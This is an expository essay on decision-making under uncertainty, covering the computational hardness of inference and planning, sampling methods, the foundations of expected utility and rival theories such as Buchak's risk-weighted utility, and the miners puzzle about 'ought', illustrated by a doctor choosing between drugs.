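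Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make the calculation easier. An estimate within 10% of the true probability would distinguish zero from any positive number, which is enough to determine whether the puzzle has a solution. An estimate that is off by at most 0.1 is easy to get by simulation when there are no data to condition on, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that getting one for a posterior is NP-hard. One can build a network in which a posterior is 0 if the puzzle has no solution and almost 1 if it has one, so even a very rough estimate would show whether a solution exists.

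Choosing the best action is hard even if the agent doesn't have to calculate its value. Suppose one action is worth 1 if every clause holds and 0 otherwise, while another is worth $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^{-n}$ for certain. The first has the higher expected utility exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Solving influence diagrams is therefore NP-hard even with a single decision and no data.

Planning under partial observation, where the agent acts on a belief state that changes over time, is harder still. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that it is PSPACE-complete for a limited number of steps, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Omid Madani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can find the best plan in every case when the number of steps is unlimited.

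That last result is often less serious than it sounds. Suppose each step's utility lies between 0 and 1 and counts for 0.9 times as much as the step before. Everything after the first 88 steps then adds at most $0.9^{88}/(1-0.9)$, which is less than 0.001. An agent can ignore those later steps and still get within 0.001 of the best possible total utility, although planning even 88 steps ahead may be hard.

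### After the exponential time hypothesis

Some hardness results assumed more than $P \neq NP$. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that for some $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) with no human input.

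Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial multiplied by

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which refutes the hypothesis. The practical gain may be tiny. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent is about $0.97n$ for a million variables. The algorithm is far from polynomial, so P may still differ from NP.

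The main casualty here is a theorem about treewidth. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag had shown that if an algorithm could perform inference on arbitrary networks in time

$$f(G) \times \lVert B \rVert^{\,o(w/\log w)},$$

then the exponential time hypothesis would be false. Here $\lVert B \rVert$ is the size of the network, $w$ is its treewidth and $f$ is any computable function of its graph $G$. They concluded that efficient inference requires bounded treewidth unless the hypothesis fails. Kwisthout (2015) extended this to finding the most probable values of a set of variables. The hypothesis has now failed, so neither conclusion has its old support. As Fortnow points out, this doesn't make the consequences of the hypothesis false. No one has to conclude that inference at high treewidth is easy.

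Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha proved a similar result that doesn't depend on the exponential time hypothesis, which they used only to get sharper bounds. In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, they asked whether some family of graphs might allow fast inference despite high treewidth. They proved that for yes-or-no variables, the running time must grow faster than any polynomial in the treewidth, whatever the family. They assumed a slightly stronger version of "P differs from NP", which allows a different algorithm for each input size, and a conjecture about grids inside graphs that Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy later proved.

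Treewidth therefore remains the right measure to check, but it can grow slowly with the size of the network. If the treewidth $w$ is at most $\log_2 n$ in a network of $n$ yes-or-no variables, then $2^w$ is at most $n$ and elimination is still efficient.

| Problem | What the hardness result assumes | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | P differs from NP | Stands |
| Approximate inference | P differs from NP; a slightly stronger assumption for randomized algorithms | Stands |
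| Solving influence diagrams | P differs from NP | Stands |
| Planning under partial observation, limited steps | P differs from PSPACE, which follows if P differs from NP | Stands |
| The same, unlimited steps | Nothing | Stands |
| Inference on yes-or-no variables in time polynomial in treewidth | Stronger version of "P differs from NP" | Stands |
| Efficient inference without bounded treewidth | Exponential time hypothesis | Support lost |

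The refutation might also make people less sure that P differs from NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note from two years earlier that gives two reasons for believing they differ. The first is that many people have looked for an efficient algorithm for SAT and failed. The second and, according to the note, more compelling reason is that such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. The failed searches were also a reason to believe the exponential time hypothesis, so they are now weaker evidence that P differs from NP.

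### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, argues from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. Part of his case concerns an agent that must always bring about the best outcome. If an oracle gave the value of each action, the agent would need only one query per action. But the agent can also combine actions, and a combination's value may differ from the sum of its parts, so the agent may have to query each combination separately. Ten possible actions give 1,023 combinations, and 30 give over a billion. If order also matters, ten actions give nearly ten million plans. Without the oracle, the agent must predict outcomes itself, so it also faces the hardness of inference. Stenseke finds similar obstacles for agents that follow moral rules or learn virtues.

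This argument depends on P differing from NP but not on the exponential time hypothesis, so the events of October 2026 don't affect it. It succeeds if a perfect machine must efficiently find the best action in every possible problem. That standard is very demanding, and we have no reason to think people meet it either.

Worst-case hardness is also weak evidence of how hard an agent's actual problems will be. It means that every algorithm is slow on some inputs, but those inputs might be rare or might never come up in a hospital. 3-SAT is hard in this sense, yet Fichte and colleagues' *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023) describes today's SAT solvers as primary tools for hard computational problems. Problem size matters too. An exponential algorithm is fine for four actions, which Stenseke notes have only 15 combinations. A polynomial algorithm can still be useless if it takes $n^{100}$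 steps.

Stenseke's best reply is that the restrictions needed to make a calculation feasible may not fit the world. For example, an agent that leaves arrows out of its causal model to keep the treewidth low may get the causes wrong. This danger is real, but it depends on the particular model. A general hardness theorem can't show that a machine will choose badly between Jill's three drugs, or between a thousand treatments with a simple causal structure.

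### Sampling

When exact calculation is too slow, an agent can simulate the model instead. For the chain of clerks, Jill's computer would pick a variant at random, then a test result, then each copy in turn. It would discard every run in which the last copy didn't read 1, and count how many of the remaining runs had variant 1. With $N$ runs left, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/N},$$

where $p$ is the true posterior. With 100 runs left, this is about 0.045. Since 0.727 is five times that far below Jill's threshold of 0.95, a hundred runs are plenty to show that she should prescribe A. The number of runs she needs doesn't depend on the length of the chain.

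Discarding runs that don't match the data works badly when the data are improbable. Suppose Jill has results from 20 independent tests, twelve of them 1 and eight of them 2, in a particular order. Only about one run in 700 million would match. She can instead keep the results fixed and weight each simulated patient by the likelihood of those results given the patient's variant. This works very well here, but in a large model a few runs can get nearly all the weight.

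Another method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts with a guess at all the hidden variables and repeatedly redraws one of them given the rest. In the long run, each combination usually appears with a frequency equal to its posterior probability. But if two hidden variables must always agree, redrawing one at a time can never change either. Dagum and Luby later found an approximation algorithm that is guaranteed to be efficient if the network contains no extreme conditional probabilities, such as those near 0. Deterministic mechanisms like Jill's don't meet this condition.

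The precision an agent needs depends on the decision. If Jill chooses wrongly between A and B, she loses $200 \times |p - 0.95|$ in expected utility. If the true posterior is 0.94 and her estimate is 0.96, she prescribes B and loses only 2. The hardest cases to tell apart are therefore those where a mistake causes the smallest loss. If death has a utility of −99,900, however, the threshold is 0.9999, and she would lose 90 by prescribing B at a posterior of 0.999. A hundred runs could easily miss a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, so she would need thousands.

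### When computing has a cost

Time spent calculating can harm the patient. Suppose Jill's computer needs a day to work out what John's full medical records imply about his variant, and a day's delay lowers utility by 1. From similar cases, she thinks there is a 40% chance that the result will leave her 99% sure of one variant or the other. Otherwise, her probability for each variant will be between 5% and 95%, where A is best. At 99%, the matching drug has an expected utility of 98, which is 8 more than A. The calculation's expected benefit is $0.4 \times 8 = 3.2$, which is more than the 1 lost to delay, so she should run it. If a day's delay lowered utility by 4, she should prescribe A immediately.

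The arithmetic is the same as for a gene test, but the calculation gives Jill no new data, only what her model and records already imply. In the standard theory, every mathematical truth has probability 1, so she would know the result from the start and her 40% would not be allowed. Savage recognized the problem in 1967, with the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To follow the theory fully, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

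Deciding whether to calculate also takes calculation, and an agent that first worked out the value of every step would never begin. One solution is to set a stopping rule in advance, such as sampling until the estimate is clearly on one side of 0.95 or an hour has passed. Another is to calculate before time becomes short. The designers of ACAS X stored the expected penalties in a table, so the system has little left to compute when another aircraft approaches.

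## Why weigh utilities by probability

After one result of 1, Jill prescribes drug A because its expected utility is 90 and drug B's is 80. But B would either cure John or kill him, and neither outcome has a utility of 80. There is also a 90% chance that he would be better off with B than with A. So it isn't obvious why Jill should choose by the average.

### The long run

One answer is that an agent who repeats a gamble many times will probably get an average utility close to the gamble's expected utility. By the law of large numbers, this becomes more likely the more often she repeats it. If Jill gave B to 1,000 patients with one result of 1, their average utility would almost certainly be between 74 and 86, below A's 90.

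The argument is much weaker with few patients. For a hundred patients, B does better than A on average only if at most four die, and the probability of that is about 2%. For ten patients, B does better only if nobody dies, and the probability rises to 35%. For one patient, the probability that B does better is 90%, so the argument that favors A for a health service seems to favor B for John.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* makes this objection to the long-run argument and adds two more. The argument requires the trials to be independent, but a patient who is still sick after one course of antibiotics is more likely to be sick after the next. And the law guarantees only that the average will *probably* be close to the expected utility, so the argument already relies on probabilities to explain why they should guide choice.

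Some versions of the law of large numbers apply to gambles that differ from one another, so a defender could appeal to the thousands of decisions Jill makes in her career. These versions require that no single gamble be large enough to dominate the total, and the decisions people worry about most are often that large. Knowing the causal model and the utilities doesn't help, because it doesn't bring the outcome of a single choice close to its expected value.

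### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument doesn't need repetition. They considered preferences among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities, and assumed four axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If $L_1$ is at least as good as $L_2$, and $L_2$ at least as good as $L_3$, then $L_1$ is at least as good as $L_3$.
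- **Continuity.** If $L_2$ ranks between $L_1$ and $L_3$, some chance of $L_1$, with $L_3$ otherwise, is exactly as good as $L_2$.
- **Independence.** $L_1$ is at least as good as $L_2$ exactly when a chance $p$ of $L_1$, with $L_3$ otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of $L_2$, with $L_3$ otherwise.

Continuity guarantees that some gamble between a full cure and death is exactly as good to Jill as a partial cure. The chance of a full cure in that gamble is the partial cure's utility, which is 0.95 on a scale where death is 0 and a full cure is 1. Independence lets Jill substitute this gamble for a partial cure wherever one appears in a lottery. Every lottery then reduces to an overall chance of a full cure, with death otherwise, and she should prefer the lottery with the higher chance.

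For example, suppose a nurse flips a coin to decide whether John gets A or B, and B has a 90% chance of curing him. After the substitution, the overall chance of a full cure is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.925.$$

This is also the lottery's expected utility on the new scale. In general, a lottery with probabilities $p_i$ of outcomes $x_i$ becomes a chance $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$ of the best outcome. Ranking lotteries by that chance is the same as ranking them by expected utility.

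Jill barely needs the theorem to choose between A and B. A is as good to her as a 95% chance of a cure, and B offers a 90% chance, so she needs only transitivity and a preference for better odds. She needs the independence axiom for more complicated choices, such as the plan with two tests, which could end in any of the three outcomes.

Some philosophers reject completeness. Someone may find neither a military career nor the priesthood better than the other, and still find neither better after the army raises its pay slightly. If she had been indifferent at first, the raise would have made the army better. Others doubt transitivity because of Warren Quinn's self-torturer. He wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and gets \$10,000 each time he turns it up by one. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he prefers each setting to the one before it, but the last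 is so painful that he would give up all the money to return to the first. Neither objection applies if the utilities are fully known, because they rank every outcome by a single number, though someone who believes in incomparable values would deny that such numbers exist.

The axioms are about rational preference, but Jill wants to know what is best for John. McCarthy, in *Probability in Ethics*, recalls Hume's claim that it isn't irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, so someone can rationally prefer something much worse. He suggests applying arguments from such axioms directly to the relation "better than". Under Independence, whether one prospect is better for John than another would then not depend on a third prospect that is equally likely either way.

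The theorem shows only that *some* scale has expected values that match the agent's preferences. If Jill already has another measure of how good outcomes are, such as how much John would enjoy his life, the theorem doesn't show that she should choose by the expected value of that measure.

### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. He treated the event she would rather bet on as the one she considers more likely. He proved that if her preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, along with a utility scale that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. He replaced the independence axiom with the sure-thing principle, under which states where two acts have the same outcome shouldn't affect which act she prefers.

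The theorem requires preferences over a huge range of acts, including, for each outcome, an act that produces it in every state. No drug in the example cures both variants, though Jill can easily imagine one. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected that other such acts are much harder to imagine, such as one that brings everyone total bliss even in a state where a meteor wipes out humanity.

Another objection is that an agent whose preferences fit a set of probabilities and utilities might not have them, since other combinations of beliefs and rules would produce the same preferences. This matters less for Jill, because she can get her probabilities from a registry and a known model instead of reconstructing them from her choices. She needs Savage only for a reason to accept the sure-thing principle.

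### Plans that no other plan beats

The statistician Abraham Wald derived Bayesian choice without assuming a prior. With one test, Jill has nine possible plans, each with one average utility among patients with variant 1 and another among patients with variant 2.

| Plan | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Best if the prior for variant 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 90 | 90 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| B on result 1, A on result 2 | 99 | 71 | 0.68 to 0.994 |
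| A on result 1, C on result 2 | 71 | 99 | 0.006 to 0.32 |
| Always B | 100 | −100 | Above 0.994 |
| Always C | −100 | 100 | Below 0.006 |
| B on result 1, C on result 2 | 80 | 80 | Never best |

"Always A" does better than the last plan under both variants, so it dominates that plan. Each of the three plans missing from the table is also dominated by another plan. By Wald's Complete Class Theorem, when the number of states is finite, every undominated plan has the highest expected utility under some prior. Conversely, if a plan has the highest expected utility under a prior that gives every state a positive probability, no other plan dominates it. So a doctor who refuses to assign a prior will still act as if she had one, unless she picks a plan that she could improve on for one variant without doing worse for the other. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility, part 4*, counts this theorem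 as support for maximizing expected utility in general as well as for having probabilities.

The table in this argument already contains averages. The 99 is an average over the test's errors among patients with variant 1. Wald's theorem therefore assumes the use of expectations when uncertainty is due to chance, and extends it to uncertainty due to ignorance. The theorem doesn't determine which prior the agent should use, or require her to use the same one in her next problem.

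### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: safe | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| First choice: risky | \$1 million | \$5 million | \$0 |
| Second choice: safer | \$0 | \$1 million | \$1 million |
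| Second choice: riskier | \$0 | \$5 million | \$0 |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. Write $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ for the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring the certain million requires

$$u_1 > 0.89u_1 + 0.1u_5 + 0.01u_0, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11u_1 > 0.1u_5 + 0.01u_0.$$

Preferring the riskier option in the second choice requires

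$$0.1u_5 + 0.9u_0 > 0.11u_1 + 0.89u_0, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.1u_5 + 0.01u_0 > 0.11u_1.$$

No utilities can satisfy both preferences. Together they violate independence and the sure-thing principle, because the two choices differ only in what tickets 1–89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option is taken.

One defense of expected utility redescribes the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than just getting nothing, because of the regret. If the two have different utilities, the contradiction disappears. But someone could excuse almost any pattern of choices by dividing outcomes finely enough. The defense also doesn't help Jill much, because her principle is to do what is best for John, and her own regret would not affect his health.

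James Joyce explains the Allais choices as a mistake in which people treat the certain million as already theirs and then give too much weight to losing it. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, accepts that this is why some people make those choices. She also cites Oliver's small study of health outcomes, in which some subjects gave reasons closer to her own account.

### Risk-weighted utility

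The best case for allowing the Allais choices is in Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014), which compares two people who both prefer \$50 to a coin flip for \$100. Alice needs exactly \$50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second \$50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility can explain both preferences only by assuming that each person values the second \$50 less than the first. Buchak thinks this misdescribes Bob. He has to decide how good and how likely the outcomes are, and also how far to trade a guaranteed minimum for a chance of something better. She thinks he can rationally make that last decision for himself.

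Explaining all caution by the declining value of money also has strange consequences. Matthew Rabin showed that if an expected-utility maximizer would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose \$100 or gain \$110 at every level of wealth, she must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose \$1,000 or gain any amount, no matter how large the gain.

In Buchak's risk-weighted formula, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are an act's outcomes from worst to best, and $r$ is the function that weights the probability of doing at least so well:

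$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(x_i \text{ or better})\big)\,\big(u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big).$$

If $r(p) = p$, this is expected utility. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, illustrates a cautious agent with $r(p) = p^2$. For such an agent, drug B is worth

$$-100 + 200p^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability that John has variant 1. This exceeds 90 only when $p$ is above $\sqrt{0.95}$, or about 0.975, compared with 0.95 for an expected-utility maximizer. The odds she needs rise from 19 to 1 to about 38 to 1. Two agreeing tests give 81 to 1, so she would still prescribe B after them.

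The same weighting permits the Allais choices. The first choice requires the gain in utility from nothing to \$5 million to be less than 2.99 times the gain from nothing to \$1 million, and the second requires it to be more than 1.21 times. A ratio of 2 satisfies both.

This dispute can arise even when the doctor knows the patient's variant, the model and the utilities. If B kills 3% of the patients whose variant it matches, it is worth 94 by expected utility to a patient with variant 1, but only 88.2 with $r(p) = p^2$, so the cautious doctor would prescribe A.

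But it matters how she came to know the utilities. Jill's 90 came from her break-even chance of 95%. If she weights risk by $p^2$, that chance puts the partial cure at

$$-100 + 200 \times 0.95^2 = 80.5,$$

and she will still switch to B at 0.95. The threshold rises to 0.975 only if 90 measures how good a partial cure is independently of her attitude to gambles. The dispute over her threshold therefore survives full knowledge of the utilities only on this second reading. On the first, the two theories agree about A and B and differ over other choices, such as Allais's. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can, which suggests that part of the disagreement is over how to describe outcomes.

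Risk weighting also makes it harder to simplify a problem. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg point out that a million dollars is a gamble over the lives it might lead to. They show that once the prizes have a realistic spread of values, Buchak's theory has trouble reproducing the Allais choices. Buchak replies that it can do so if the spreads are lopsided, and that people in thought experiments don't treat the prizes as gambles.

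The drug example has the same difficulty. Suppose the utility of 100 for a full cure is an average of 90 and 110, with equal chances. An expected-utility maximizer can ignore this because her threshold stays at 0.95, but the cautious doctor's threshold rises from 0.975 to 0.987. Buchak thinks it is right that the cautious doctor needs to know more, but this is a real disadvantage for a doctor who can never describe outcomes completely.

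### Looking only at the worst case

A more extreme rule, maximin, is to choose the act with the best worst-case outcome. Under maximin, Jill prescribes A whenever any doubt remains. Even if twenty independent tests agree, giving odds of $10^{19}$ to 1, she gives John A because B could still kill him. Maximin has some appeal when an agent knows nothing about the probabilities, but Jill knows them and maximin doesn't use them.

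Maximin also fails to distinguish between options with the same worst outcome. If A is out of stock and one test has given result 1, B has a 90% chance of curing John and C has a 10% chance. Both could kill him, so a doctor who uses maximin is indifferent between them. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows how to avoid this while still giving priority to the worst case. He lets the risk weights be infinite, so the worst outcome can outweigh all the others, but a better chance of a good outcome still counts in an option's favor. The doctor would then choose B over C, though she would still choose A over both if it were in stock.

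### Sure losses in a series of choices

Violating independence can leave an agent certain to lose money. Suppose an agent with $r(p) = p^2$ assigns utility 0 to winning nothing, 1 to \$1 million and 2 to \$5 million. In Allais's first choice, she values the risky option at 0.990 and the certain million at 1, so she takes the million.

Now suppose she chooses only after learning whether the ticket is above 89. If it is, the risky option has a 10/11 chance of paying \$5 million. She values this at $2 \times (10/11)^2 \approx 1.65$, so she takes the risk. Beforehand, she foresees this choice and disapproves of it, so she would pay a small fee to have the risky option removed. Whatever the ticket, she then ends up with a million minus the fee, when she could have paid nothing and chosen the full million.

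Peter Hammond and Edward McClennen turned this kind of case into a general argument. As Thoma sets out McClennen's version, expected utility follows, given some technical assumptions, from three principles:

1. An agent should choose in a series of decisions as she would if she picked a whole plan at the start.
2. At each later point, she should choose as if the rest of the problem were a new one.
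3. She shouldn't make plans that she can foresee she won't carry out.

Few people dispute the third principle. An agent can give up the second and avoid the loss by resolute choice, sticking to her original plan as she could with free data. Mark Machina argues that the second principle is so close to independence that relying on it begs the question. He has a point, since following it means disregarding what might have happened on tickets 1–89, which is exactly what she cares about. But giving it up is awkward too, because after learning that her ticket is above 89, she has to refuse a gamble that she would accept if someone offered it to her fresh.

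This dispute survives in full when the model and utilities are known, because the example leaves nothing out except which ticket comes up.

### Likelihoods without a prior

Jill's causal model specifies how often the test is right for each variant, but not how common the variants are. Without the registry, she might have no good basis for a prior.

Daniel Ellsberg's urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win \$100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. Most would also rather win \$100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. The first preference implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse. In each pair, a yellow ball pays the same under both bets, so these preferences also violate the sure-thing principle. A preference for known odds would explain both choices.

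One way to represent this kind of ignorance is a set of priors, each of which the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose Jill can say only that the prior for variant 1 is between 0.2 and 0.8. After one result of 1, her posterior is between 0.69 and 0.97, so B is worth anything from 38 to 95, while A is worth 90. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) describes several rules for such cases:

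| Rule | Jill's choice after one result of 1 |
|---|---|
| Highest worst-case expected utility | A |
| Weighted average of the worst and best cases | A, unless the best case gets more than about 92% of the weight |
| Any act that is best under at least one prior | A or B |
| Any act that no single alternative beats under every prior | A or B |

After two results of 1, the posterior is at least 0.953 under every prior in her set. B is then best under all of them, so every rule selects B. But if her set included every prior strictly between 0 and 1, no number of tests would narrow it, because for any run of results there is a prior extreme enough to offset it.

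The last two rules can disagree. Suppose John comes from one of two populations and Jill has no idea which. In one, 98% of people have variant 1, and in the other, 98% have variant 2. B is worth 96 under the first population's prior and C is worth 96 under the second's, so A is not best under either, and the third rule forbids it. The fourth rule allows A because neither B nor C beats it under both priors. Forbidding A here is the same mistake as in Jackson's case, with populations in place of variants. If Jill also includes the priors in between, A is best under many of them, and the third rule allows it.

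Adam Elga objects to every rule of this kind. Suppose someone offers Jill a bet that pays \$15 if John has variant 1 and costs her \$10 otherwise, and then a second bet with the variants reversed. Taking both would earn her \$5 for certain. With priors from 0.2 to 0.8, a permissive rule lets her refuse each bet in turn and get nothing. A strict rule would settle which bets she should take, but then her evidence would determine exact betting odds, and it is unclear why it couldn't also determine an exact probability. Defenders of sets of priors reply that she should evaluate the second bet in light of having refused the first. This seems reasonable, although it again makes her choice depend on the past as well as the future.

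Knowing the model and the utilities doesn't settle this dispute, because neither contains the missing number. A registry like the one in the drug example settles it by providing that number.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Suppose someone offers Jill drug D, which kills John unless something astonishing happens. With probability $p$, it produces an outcome with utility $M$. D has a higher expected utility than A when

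$$pM - 100(1-p) > 90, \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{190}{M + 100}.$$

If $M$ is 100, as for a full cure, $p$ must be above 0.95. If $M$ is a million, a chance of 1 in 5,000 is enough. If utility has no upper bound, then however small $p$ is, some outcome is good enough to make D the right choice. Squaring the probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough $M$ also makes up for a small $p^2$.

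Unbounded utilities can also make expectations infinite. In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713, someone flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2^n$ if that takes $n$ flips. If the prizes are in units of utility, each possible number of flips adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Adding 1 to every prize makes the game better however the coin lands, but its expected utility is still infinite. Mark Colyvan solves this second problem by taking the difference between two acts in each state and averaging the differences, which makes the improved game better by 1. But his rule agrees with expected utility whenever the number of states is finite, so it still favors drug D.

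An agent could instead put an upper bound on utility. Savage's axioms imply such a bound. But she would then be almost indifferent to improvements near it. Suppose the bound is 1,000 and she already has an outcome worth 999. She should refuse any gamble with a 0.2% chance of an outcome worth 0, however good the prize, because its expected utility can't exceed 998. If utility measures something like the number of lives saved, it is hard to see why extra lives should stop mattering.

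The other option is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended. But whether a probability is small depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. A drug's 3% risk of death could come from 3,000 separate causes, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. A doctor who ignored them one by one would conclude that the drug was safe. If she added them up first, she would need a rule for which possibilities to group together.

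Full knowledge of the model and the utilities doesn't settle this dispute. If the utilities are unbounded, the agent must either accept that tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes can determine her choice or stop maximizing expected utility. If they are bounded, she can't choose the bound, which limits how much a small probability can matter. In the drug example, the utilities of any two outcomes differ by at most 200, so a one-in-a-million possibility can change an expected utility by at most 0.0002.

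## Applying a known ethical principle when the facts are uncertain

Jill's ethical principle is to do what is best for John. That would settle her choice if she knew his variant. Since she doesn't, "what is best for John" might mean the drug that will help him most, the one that probably will, or the one with the best prospects overall. After one result of 1, B is probably the drug that would help him most, but A has the best prospects. So a principle can settle every case where the facts are known and still leave open what to do when they aren't.

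### Three senses of "ought"

Suppose John has variant 2, but two independent tests both gave result 1, which happens to one such patient in a hundred. Jill also misreads the second result as 2. Given the facts, she ought to prescribe C, the only drug that would cure him. Given her evidence, which favors variant 1 by 81 to 1, she ought to prescribe B. Given her belief that the tests disagree, she ought to prescribe A. Philosophers call these the objective, evidence-relative (or "prospective") and subjective senses of "ought".

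The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why the objective sense can't be the only one that matters. First, in Jackson's original case, nobody would blame Jill for prescribing A, but people would blame her for prescribing B even if it cured John. Second, she can't follow an instruction to prescribe whichever drug is the cure. Some philosophers, whom Andrew Sepielli calls "debaters", think "ought" has a single sense and argue about which it is, while "dividers" accept two or more.

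### The miners

The disagreement is sharper in a second case, in which flood water is about to reach ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers don't know which, and they have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides and only the miner who is lowest down drowns. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) consider it obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Their paper, *Ifs and Oughts*, takes the case from Derek Parfit, who credits it to Donald Regan.

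But it also seems true that the rescuers ought to block A if the miners are in A, and ought to block B if the miners are in B. The miners are in one or the other, so it appears to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B, which contradicts the obvious answer.

A philosopher who accepts only the objective sense of "ought" can deny that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. G. E. Moore held this kind of view, but added that we can be justified in saying we ought to do something if it will probably turn out best. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this doesn't help the rescuers, who know for certain that blocking neither shaft isn't the best option given all the facts. The probable absence of another car also wouldn't justify speeding through a blind crossing.

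A philosopher who accepts only the subjective sense can instead deny that the rescuers ought to block A if the miners are in A, since the rescuers don't know where the miners are. This view is hard to reconcile with how people give advice. Someone who knows that the miners are in A might tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." If "ought" concerned only what the rescuers know, the adviser would be wrong.

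McCarthy discusses the same problem with a pharmacist who knows that drug B is the cure and tells the doctor that she ought to use it. He answers that the advice gives the doctor new evidence, and that given this evidence she ought to use B. Kolodny and MacFarlane think this kind of answer doesn't account for the adviser's disagreement with what the rescuers have just said. It also fails if the rescuers don't trust the adviser, because they then learn nothing from the advice, even though the adviser was right to believe it.

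Dividers can say that the rescuers and the adviser are both right, in different senses of "ought". But then the two aren't disagreeing, and it is odd for the adviser to begin with "No". Two senses may not be enough either. Suppose another adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will flow. If the rescuers block neither shaft, a clay wall will collapse, seal off A and send all the water into B. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide, drowning one miner. This adviser tells them to block A, which is certain to save nine. Blocking A isn't the best option given all the facts or given what the rescuers know, so the advice seems to need a third sense of "ought". Jackson called the result an "annoying profusion" of oughts.

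Kolodny and MacFarlane accept every premise but reject the inference. They think "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A" is true, but the rescuers can't always combine it with the fact that the miners are in A to conclude that they ought to block A. They therefore deny that modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is generally valid for such sentences.

Another argument claims that the rescuers know they objectively ought to block *a* shaft, since blocking A and blocking B are both ways of doing that. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) objects that if they blocked a shaft, they might block the wrong one and kill everyone. It isn't true that one objectively ought to do something that would make matters worse, so the rescuers can't know that they ought to block a shaft.

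Much of this dispute is about how the word "ought" works. McCarthy, Kolodny, MacFarlane and the dividers can all agree that the rescuers should leave both shafts open. They still need to decide whose probabilities count, which McCarthy argues is an ethical question. Someone who sees ethics as coordinating people to produce good outcomes might use only objective probabilities, while someone who sees it as a fair compromise between people with different beliefs might use each person's own probabilities, however eccentric.

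### Why a ranking of outcomes is not enough

Suppose the rescuers' principle is to save as many miners as possible. This ranks every outcome, so it settles every choice in which they know what will happen. Now let $p$ be their probability that the miners are in A, and $u(n)$ the utility of saving $n$ miners, with $u(0) = 0$. Blocking A has a higher expected utility than blocking neither shaft when

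$$p\,u(10) > u(9).$$

If $u(n) = n$, they should block A when $p$ is above 0.9. If $u(n) = n^2$, the threshold is 0.81, and if $u(n) = \sqrt{n}$, it is about 0.95. All three functions rank the outcomes in the same order, so they lead to the same choice whenever the facts are certain. Someone who knows only that more survivors are better can't tell which threshold is right.

Allan Gibbard, whom Kolodny and MacFarlane quote, makes this point about objective oughts in general. If the possible car at the blind crossing were instead a possible mud puddle, the probabilities and the ranking of the outcomes would stay the same, but speeding through might be fine.

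Even a principle that assigns numbers to outcomes may not determine how cautious to be when the facts are uncertain. A utilitarian may hold that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she can combine this view with expected utility theory and use any increasing function of total welfare as her utility function. Twice the welfare then needn't have twice the utility, so her theory is compatible with different degrees of caution.

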